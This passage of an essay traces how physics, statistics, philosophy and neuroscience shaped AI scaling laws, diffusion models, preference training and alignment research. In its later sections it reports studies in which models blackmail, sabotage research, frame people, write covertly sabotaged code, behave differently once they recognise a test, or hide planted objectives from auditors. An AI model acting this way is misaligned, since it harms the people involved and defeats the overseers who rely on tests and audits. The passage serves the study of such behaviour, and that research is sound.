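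In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan's group hadn't counted the weights that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. If you start from the Chinchilla formula, leave out the same weights and look only at small models, you get an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78.

The Chinchilla paper also had mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The Chinchilla paper's original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted its own advice. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published formula even worse. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per weight. Schaeffer,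 Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that some of the reported model sizes differed by up to 15% from what the standard formula gives, but this hardly affected the result.

Errors like these can be expensive. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the most popular fitting method, which draws a parabola through the losses of different-sized models trained with the same computing budget. The true curve isn't quite a parabola. The paper estimates that this mismatch and a poor choice of test models wasted 6.5% of the computing for Meta's Llama 3, and values the waste at $1.4 million. That value is probably too low, because at the paper's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 6.5% of the roughly 31 million chip-hours Meta reported would cost about $4 million.

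The formula may need changing too. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of joining model size and data. On one large set of training runs, this cut the error in predictions for larger models by about two-thirds. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that small choices in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many researchers don't report the details needed to check their work.

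Companies now also consider the cost of running a model when they choose its size. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. The specific numbers from 2020 were out of date within a few years, but developers still train many small models to predict how a large one will perform.

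### What the physicists brought

Kaplan was a theoretical physicist. He and his colleagues compared the scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing each molecule. They hoped somebody would find the "statistical mechanics" that explained their "thermodynamics".

In 2008 Yudkowsky praised physicists for getting a long way on little evidence and for rejecting explanations that explain nothing. Kaplan's group instead collected a lot of evidence and published formulas they couldn't explain. Burfoot was closer to right when he complained that AI researchers had copied the mathematics of physics and ignored its "obsession with reality", since the scaling laws came from that obsession.

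Finding these power laws didn't take a physicist either. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and co-authors at the Chinese company Baidu, who had already measured power laws for several kinds of network. Physicists are used to looking for straight lines on logarithmic axes, but so are many engineers and economists.

Physicists have also tried to explain why networks learn at all. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, points out that there are 2⁹ black-and-white pictures of nine pixels, and so 2^(2⁹), or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to sort them into two classes. Roberts used this count to ask how a network can learn any concept from a limited number of examples; Yudkowsky had used the same kind of count to argue that a network might learn the wrong concept of a smile. Roberts found a parallel in physics, where N particles could in principle interact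 in about 2^N combinations, far too many to measure. But real particles interact a few at a time and only with their neighbours, so the number of interactions grows only in proportion to N, and this sparsity is why physicists can learn the laws. Roberts thought that learnable problems must have some similar structure, and he wanted physicists to help find it.

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) shows what such a theory might look like. Its model predicts each word only from the word before it, and a bottleneck limits how much the model can represent. Enoch and Dohmatob assume word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and a great many are rare. From this they derive a scaling law of the familiar form, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on real text. Roughly speaking, a larger model does better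 because it has room for rarer words. A transformer is far more complicated, so this may be only part of the explanation.

According to *is ai physical*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, and their assumptions may fail on messy web data. That caution seems right so far. Engineers routinely use fitted scaling laws, but they could do most of their work without any theory of where the laws come from.

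### Diffusion models

Physics contributed a method as well as a style of work. Many image generators are *diffusion models*, whose basic idea comes from *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015). Noise is added to an image in small steps until no trace of the original remains, much as a drop of ink spreads through water until its shape is gone. A network is then trained to reverse the process.

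In each step, the program shrinks the picture's values slightly and adds a little random noise:

x′ = √(1 − β) x + √β ε

Here x is the picture, ε is the noise and β is a small number. With β = 0.01, a thousand steps reduce the original picture to less than 1% of its strength, leaving almost pure noise. No network can recover the picture from this all at once, but a single step changes so little that the network only has to estimate a small correction to reverse it. A result from 1949 guarantees that when the steps are small enough, the reverse steps have the same simple mathematical form as the forward steps. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the learned corrections one after another.

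This also avoided an old problem with probability. A network can give every picture a score, but to turn the scores into probabilities you have to divide by the total for all possible pictures, and there are too many to add up. In a diffusion model, each small step has a probability that is easy to calculate.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wrote that they used ideas from physics "rather than from variational Bayesian methods", though they acknowledged that their training objective was similar to one used in those methods. The pictures they generated were small and crude. Diffusion became popular after 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley simplified the training and produced much better images. It is the clearest example in recent AI of an idea that came from physics, as convolution had come from neuroscience.

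### How many of the researchers were physicists?

There is plenty of evidence that physicists hold important jobs in AI, but there are few counts of them. 周 (2026), in *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (roughly, "This generation of AI bosses all studied physics"), describes the founders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, studied physics before doing doctoral research on nerve cells in the retina. Kaplan became its chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, who also has a doctorate in theoretical physics, its chief architect. Amodei has said that many of the founders were current or former physicists who already knew one another from physics, which helps to explain the concentration, since people recruit their friends.

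When Anthropic's technical staff numbered 24, an employee informally counted twelve people with doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in machine learning. The employee thought the company was unusual. I don't know of a comparable count for the whole industry.

Physicists also had ordinary reasons to change fields. In a conversation about how to interest physicists in AI research, especially research on its risks, Kaplan said that people who wanted to leave academic physics were mostly looking for better pay than a postdoctoral job offered, more practical work or a clearer benefit to the world (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, the hosts wondered whether physicists have special abilities for studying large models or whether this is "just herd behavior".

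In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) gives one physicist's view of why physics training helps. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and found that large networks still had no reliable theory, but that systematic experiments taught people a lot. Physicists are used to working this way, as are many chemists and biologists. The skill that seems to transfer is measuring a system nobody understands. Quantum mechanics, to which Yudkowsky had devoted the spring of 2008, has little to do with it.

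### Training on sixteen thousand chips

Most of the work of building a large model is engineering, which Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes in unusual detail. The largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

No single chip could hold the model. For each of its 405 billion weights, the training program stored the weight itself, its slope and several other numbers, about 16 bytes in all. That makes 6.5 trillion bytes, enough to fill the memory of 81 chips before they processed any text. Meta's engineers split the work in four ways at once. They gave different text to different groups of chips, gave different layers to different chips within a group, divided the large matrices inside each layer, and cut long passages into pieces. The chips constantly had to exchange results, and they ran at only about 40% of their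 maximum speed.

Training also stopped unexpectedly 419 times in one 54-day period, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because every chip waits for the others, one failure could halt thousands. The engineers wrote software to find the fault, replace the machine and restart from a saved copy, and they kept the chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time. They also noticed that training slowed by 1% or 2% around midday, when the air was warmer.

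Numerical precision is less visible but just as important. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so engineers often use a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Near 1, the numbers it can represent are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1, even if the addition is repeated a thousand times. Gradient descent consists largely of tiny changes like this, so programs usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model with many of the calculations in 8 bits. To preserve accuracy, its engineers regularly moved partial sums into a more precise format. In 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, found that the attention scores in a test model had grown past 1,000, which can ruin a training run, and changed its optimiser to limit them.

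Developers also had to choose the training text. DeepMind took 45% of Chinchilla's training text from its main web collection and 30% from books. It used Wikipedia about three and a half times over but only a fifth of the news articles it had collected. Meta removed duplicates from its data, trained other models to rate the quality of web pages, and settled on a mixture with about a quarter mathematics and reasoning and 17% code. It chose these shares partly by training small models on different mixtures.

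Someone who had followed the reading lists of the 2000s would have known almost nothing about this, though Wang's programming courses would have helped a little. This work is an example of Hanson's "thousands of small insights", although AI systems now do a growing share of it.

### The bitter lesson

In March 2019 the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that for seventy years AI researchers had tried to build their own knowledge into programs, and that general methods that use more computing power had always worked better in the end.

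Sutton's first example was chess. Many researchers had tried to capture how good players think, and were unhappy when a program that searched huge numbers of moves beat Kasparov in 1997. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later, though the winning program used learning as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced features that people had designed. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but gets in the way in the long run.

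Sutton agreed with the young Yudkowsky that the contents of minds are enormously complicated. But he concluded that people should stop building in those contents and build only the methods that can find them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in "A Better Lesson". People were still contributing ingenuity, he said, by building some knowledge of pictures into convolutional networks, preparing the data and designing the chips. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper fast enough to make up for a lack of design.

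Later events support both men to some extent, Brooks when data is limited and Sutton when there is much more of it. In 2020 researchers at Google trained transformers to classify images. Transformers have much less built-in knowledge of pictures than convolutional networks do. They did worse than good convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million.

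A better objection is that the lesson can't be used to choose among general methods. Hugo de Garis also relied on a general method and fast hardware, evolving thousands of small networks, but he never built the artificial brain he wanted. Evolutionary search, theorem proving and gradient descent can all use any amount of computing power. Researchers tried them and found out which one was worth scaling.

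In a 2025 interview, Sutton said that language models use huge amounts of computing power but also depend heavily on human knowledge, in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, today's models will become another example of his lesson.

### What training rewards

Training rewards a language model for giving accurate probabilities, which is one of the things Bayesians care about most, though nobody has to calculate with Bayes' theorem to train one.

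Log loss in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so the loss is 2 bits if p was 1/4 and 1 bit if it was 1/2. Suppose that in some kind of sentence, the next word is "not" exactly a quarter of the time. A model that always gives "not" a probability of 25% has an average loss of 0.81 bits on the yes-or-no question of whether it comes next. The average rises to 1 bit if the model gives 50%, and to 1.14 bits if it is overconfident and gives 5%. The average loss is always lowest when the model's probability matches the real frequency, so gradient descent pushes the model towards matching it.

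Researchers call a predictor *calibrated* if things it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model was very well calibrated on exam questions after its first stage of training. Its calibration became much worse after further training to give answers that people prefer, because that stage doesn't reward accurate prediction alone.

The same numbers measure how well a model compresses data, which was the idea behind Hutter's prize. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hutter, used Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43% of their original size and recorded speech to 16%, better than the standard formats PNG and FLAC. These figures don't count the size of Chinchilla itself, which is far larger than anything it compressed.

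Hoffmann and colleagues call the perfect predictor in their formula the "Bayes classifier", a standard name in statistics for the predictor with the lowest possible error. The name doesn't mean that the training program stores or revises beliefs.

### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. If you give it three Spanish words with their English translations and then a fourth Spanish word, it will usually translate the fourth. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Stanford proposed that the model is approximately doing Bayesian inference, in which it infers which task probably produced the examples and predicts accordingly.

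A simpler case shows why this might happen. Suppose you train a network to predict coin tosses, with half the sequences from fair coins and half from coins that land heads 90% of the time. You then give it three heads in a row. The biased coin produces this with probability 0.729 and the fair one with probability 0.125, so the chance that this coin is biased is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or 85%. The chance that the next toss is heads is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 84%. Predicting any other probability raises the average loss. A network that minimizes the loss therefore has to give the Bayesian answer, even if its internal computation doesn't resemble Bayes' theorem.

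Real networks may not get that far, and researchers have tested them:

- In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on problems in which the network had to find a straight-line rule from examples. With few different rules in training, the network behaved like a Bayesian who expected only those rules. With many, it handled new rules well, which a Bayesian with that narrow prior would not.
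- In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes used a test that any Bayesian must pass on data like these coin tosses. Your average future prediction has to equal your present one. In the coin example, the prediction rises to 87% after another head and falls to 72% after a tail, but the weighted average is still 84%. Several large language models failed this test, and their uncertainty didn't shrink in the right way as they saw more examples.
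- In 2025 Ritwik Gupta and colleagues asked language models to predict biased coins. The models started out with a poor prior, usually too much in favour of heads, but then revised it roughly as Bayes' theorem requires.

I think models approximate Bayesian inference on problems that resemble their training, with errors large enough to matter. This fits Yudkowsky's 2008 claim about buried Bayesian structure fairly well. His claim ruled out very little, but Falck and colleagues found a version that evidence could disprove.

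### Why nobody trains a frontier model the Bayesian way

A more literal way to build a Bayesian machine is to draw a network of causes and effects, as Pearl did. This works well for diagnosing faults in an engine, where someone can list the parts, but nobody can list the variables that determine the next word of an arbitrary document.

The other is to keep a neural network but treat its weights as uncertain. Ordinary training finds one good set of weights. A Bayesian would consider every possible set, give each a probability according to how well it explains the data, and average their predictions. Even if each of Chinchilla's 70 billion weights could take only two values, there would still be 2^(70 billion) sets, which is too many to sum over, as it was for Sohl-Dickstein's pictures.

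Approximations exist, but they need a lot more memory or computation. The simplest kind stores a range for each weight instead of a single value, which doubles the number of values to learn. Training ten networks and averaging their predictions takes ten times as much computation as training one. In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at New York University and Google used 512 specialised chips to do the calculation much more accurately for small networks. The results were better than those from one ordinary network or an average of several, but surprisingly poor when the test data differed from the training data.

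For a language model, it is usually better to use the extra computing power for a larger model or more text. Uncertainty about the weights matters most when data is scarce, and these models have trillions of tokens. Bayesian methods do better with small datasets. TabPFN, from Frank Hutter's group in Freiburg (not Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI), is a transformer that learns to imitate Bayesian inference on millions of artificial tables. It is still trained by gradient descent, and it makes very good predictions from small tables of real data.

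### How the early writers changed their minds

In late 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what GPT-3 had shown. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", meaning Amodei's belief in scaling, because Amodei had come close to predicting it. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any, and said his theory wasn't supposed to produce such predictions except in rare cases.

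This is a fair defence of a theory about where AI will end up. It also means the theory was little help to a student choosing what to learn in 2010, because the student needed to know which methods would work next.

Yudkowsky still doubted that "Stack More Layers", his name for building larger networks, would be enough. He said he had other ideas about how to reach AGI but thought it dangerous to publish them. He compared GPT-3's fluent sentences about economics to a calculator's perfect arithmetic. He thought that even if a later version could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by using arguments it had read, it might be unable to do science. He admitted that he had slightly underestimated the distance between an ordinary person and Einstein, citing the couple of years Go programs had taken to get from professional level to beating everyone.

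By March 2023 he had changed his mind further, saying in an interview that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had expected this technology to get. His 2025 book with Soares describes modern AIs as grown rather than crafted, which is nearly the opposite of his plan for a seed AI. Language models now prove theorems that are hard for mathematicians, so he underestimated where this line of work would lead. His narrower claim is harder to judge, because developers have added a lot to the original method, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

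Goertzel has changed his views less. In a 2023 paper he argued that language models wouldn't become AGI by themselves but might be useful parts of a larger system, much as he had argued about every other single technique.

Hutter still holds his theory but has revised his advice on what to study. In *Required Skills and Responsibilities for various AGI Job Roles*, he recalls that giving this advice was easy in 2007, because his own book was essentially the only one on the mathematical foundations of AGI. He still recommends his old study guide to research scientists who want to explore new ideas and perhaps prove theorems, but says it has too much mathematics and theory for most of the other fourteen roles on his list. A research engineer, for example, needs Python, C++, prototyping, optimisation, debugging and version control. Physics and Bayesian reasoning don't appear among the key skills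 for any role, though statistical analysis appears twice.

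## 2017 to 2026: the skills used in alignment work

Since 2017 most alignment research has been experiments on neural networks, so it has required many of the same skills as making the networks more capable. Alignment researchers have also turned to statistics, philosophy and neuroscience for ways to find out what people want, describe good behaviour, look inside a network and test it. Developers can use a method for years before anyone checks whether it works, and a method that works may not have needed every field it borrowed from.

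### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but for many tasks nobody can write one down. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict such judgments and used its predictions as the reward.

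The prediction formula comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the network gives clip A a reward of r_A and clip B a reward of r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted chance that the person prefers A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2. Chess ratings use the same formula, with a reward gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points. Researchers train the network with the same log loss they use for language models. If the network gives A a 73% chance and the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent moves the two rewards closer together.

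Christiano and colleagues note that the formula is also a case of a rule for human choice associated with the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. The idea can therefore be credited partly to psychology, specifically to the mathematical study of choice, which the reading lists of the 2000s mostly left out.

In the experiments, an agent practised a task while people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and the reward network learned from their answers. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents given the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Results on Atari games were more mixed. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to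 score, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. Hibbard's 2001 proposal had the same outline, with happy faces instead of preferred clips, and in 2004 he too wanted people to keep correcting the recogniser.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers produced by models. The researchers trained a reward network to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it.

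The contractors preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors chose the trained one 85% of the time, a reward gap of about 1.7 under the formula. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the trained models' answers included invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Tests for social bias showed no significant improvement.

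The experiment tested whether people like the contractors preferred the method's results, and they clearly did. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in general. Most of the work was machine learning and software engineering. The rest was choosing raters, giving them clear instructions and checking their answers, which psychologists learn to do, but so does anyone who runs surveys.

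### Writing down what a model should be

A ranking records which answer somebody preferred, but not the reason. Some developers therefore also write a constitution, a long description of how a model should behave, and use it in training. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who both have doctorates in philosophy. Its other contributors include Kaplan, Karnofsky and several versions of Claude, the model it describes.

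The constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules, though it grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. A rule can teach a model more than developers intended. If they train a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good, the model may learn that it is the kind of assistant that cares most about protecting itself.

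Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to give more weight to human oversight than to its other ethical principles. They argue that training is unreliable, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and that a good person in that position would let others check and stop them. This is a philosophical argument, and they give it in full because they want the model to agree with it.

The idea that a model needs reasons can be tested, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested it. They used fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of it on different kinds of text:

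- About 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.
- Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them, with 85 million tokens, to about 1%.
- Conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice did as well as the larger set with only 3 million tokens. The model trained on these also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour.

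In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories showed characters with good mental health, who set boundaries and didn't criticise themselves too harshly. They don't know whether this psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

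These large effects support the view that explanations generalise better than examples of good behaviour alone. They don't show that the explanations had to come from philosophers, because nobody compared this constitution with one by, say, judges or novelists. Claude also did most of the writing. To make the advice conversations, it drafted and revised the user's question, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that last rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. A few people's philosophical writing can thus affect a great deal of training data, but engineers and, increasingly, models do the work of turning it into data.

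### Linear algebra and borrowed neuroscience

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. At each layer, a language model represents each token of text as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so researchers can look for it with linear algebra.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words. For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's vectors over those stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main patterns in emotionally neutral text, and removed those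 patterns from the emotion vectors.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the resulting directions affect behaviour by asking the model to choose between the activities in every pair from a list of 64, then converting its choices to Elo scores. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point rise turns an even choice into a 77% preference. The experiment required a list of emotion words and undergraduate mathematics, but no particular theory of emotion. They say the result doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

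A theory from neuroscience played a larger part in work Anthropic published three months later. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously, and we can report and reason about a piece of information once it enters a small shared channel. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude.

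Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry in the table measures how much one number in the model's final layer changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. They averaged these tables over a thousand texts to get a matrix J for each layer. For a vector h from that layer, they calculated

softmax(W norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final vector into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of the words that h makes the model more likely to use, either immediately or later on. While the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

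The researchers used the theory to choose what to test next, such as whether the model can report the contents of this "workspace" and reason with them. In one experiment, they asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the direction for its choice, such as "soccer", with the direction for another word, such as "rugby". Across 14 categories, the new word was among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

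The researchers also split the model's vector for each concept into a part made of lens directions and the remainder. Swapping the first part worked on 59% of trials, even though it contained only 6% or 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder, which contained about 93%, worked on 5%. Neuroscientists use similar logic when they stimulate or disable part of a brain to find out what that part does.

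Neuroscientists directly influenced this research. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discussed the work with one of its authors in May and June 2026. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the paper changed during this time, partly in response to their queries. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on another model, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

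Even so, the neuroscience may not have been necessary for the tool. In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had published a simpler version without J, called the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in the earlier layers. The theory probably contributed more to the choice of experiments than to the method of reading the network.

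Alignment researchers took the idea of a *model organism* from biology. Biologists breed mice with a disease in order to study it, and alignment researchers train models to misbehave for the same reason. One such model was trained to write subtly sabotaged code. When it received an ordinary request, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" before the model had written anything.

### Tests with a known answer

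The lens also showed that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem psychologists know well from experiments on people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in the standard test, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the scenario. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these words and others like them, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A good score may therefore measure how well the model recognises a test.

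A second difficulty with evaluations is that an auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can't tell whether there was anything to find. One answer, familiar from the experimental sciences, is to plant a problem and see whether the auditors find it. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, summarises a trial in which four teams examined a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams found it, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

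In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the checks Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor picked out the three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 tries, so this evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The sabotaging models also hadn't been trained to hide what they did.

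A much larger experiment compared auditing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models in all. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An attempt counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

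| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and another AI that writes many opening passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and another AI that gets the model to write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and another AI that writes the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and records of conversations from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
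| Chat, and a direction meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but often reduced success on the hardest ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence and still not help, because the investigator used it too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

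The 896 attempts with each set of tools aren't independent, because success varied widely by behaviour. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered one behaviour, related to animal welfare, in 60 of 64 attempts, and another, deferring to users, in only 17 of 64. The standard error of the 35.5% figure would be about 1.6 percentage points if the attempts were independent, and 6.4 points if all 16 attempts on a model always had the same result, leaving only 56 separate observations. Even with the larger error, the gap between 35.5% and 58.0% is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 58.0% and 53.2% may be.

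Interpretability is one method that people use before they know how much it helps. Auditors at Anthropic have used it on real models, and it has produced striking individual findings. But in a fair comparison, asking a model many varied questions worked better. A more capable investigator or better tools could change this. AuditBench appeared five months before the Jacobian lens, so it tested only the older logit lens, which gave little benefit.

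### From social scientists to engineers

Employers' views of which skills alignment work needs have changed along with the methods. In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, pointed out that training AIs on people's answers works only if the answers are good, and that people are biased and often lack the relevant knowledge. They were especially interested in *debate*, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges. The AIs of the time couldn't argue well enough, so Irving and Askell proposed studying debate with human debaters, which would require people who could design experiments on human reasoning.

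Researchers ran such experiments, with mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they had little time to read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let judges question two debaters who had read a story that the judges couldn't see. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The right kind of experiment came from social science, although researchers in language processing did much of the work.

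In "AI Safety Needs Great Engineers" (2021), Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that anyone who could make a substantial contribution to a major machine learning library should apply to the large safety laboratories. Eight years earlier, Muehlhauser's institute had been looking for people to prove theorems, not for great programmers.

Somewhat more systematic evidence was available by 2024. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones, Kidd and colleagues, MATS interviewed 31 people in the field. The paper sorts researchers into Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing line of research; Connectors, who come up with new lines of research; and Amplifiers, who manage and support other people. It reports that organisations with fewer than ten staff and safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted Iterators, while growing organisations with ten to thirty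 staff most wanted Amplifiers.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS Research reports in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* that employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Putting safety research into a company's products requires senior software engineers, because a change that makes a model less harmful must not make it worse at coding or at following instructions. Candidates for governance jobs mainly lacked experience of how governments work.

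Interviewees also wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising problems and plan a project without constant guidance. Nobody offers a course in it, and employers mostly judged it by asking someone they trusted who had worked with the candidate. There were too few senior people to train newcomers, so organisations preferred to hire people who needed little supervision. Experienced people from other fields also find it hard to get into the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and other work, who called the move their most complicated career change.

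This evidence shows what employers believe they need. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked them, though they seemed to point in the right direction. The categories describe how people work, not what they studied, so the interviews can't show whether a physicist makes a better Iterator than a psychologist.

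Courses have changed too. Soares's 2014 guide sent newcomers to textbooks on logic and probability. In 2026 MAIA, a student group at MIT, expected students in its course to distinguish several kinds of evaluation, explain why a model's awareness of being tested can make them unreliable, and argue both for and against relying on interpretability to detect deception. Its suggested reading includes the workspace research and was mostly published in the previous three years. Such a list is closer to current practice than the older ones were, but it will probably go out of date faster.

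### Inviting other fields back

The British government has taken a broader view. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute, where Irving became chief scientist, launched the Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers in subjects "from computer sciences to cognitive science". The institute says progress "won't come from one discipline alone" and names the cognitive sciences, learning theory and information theory.

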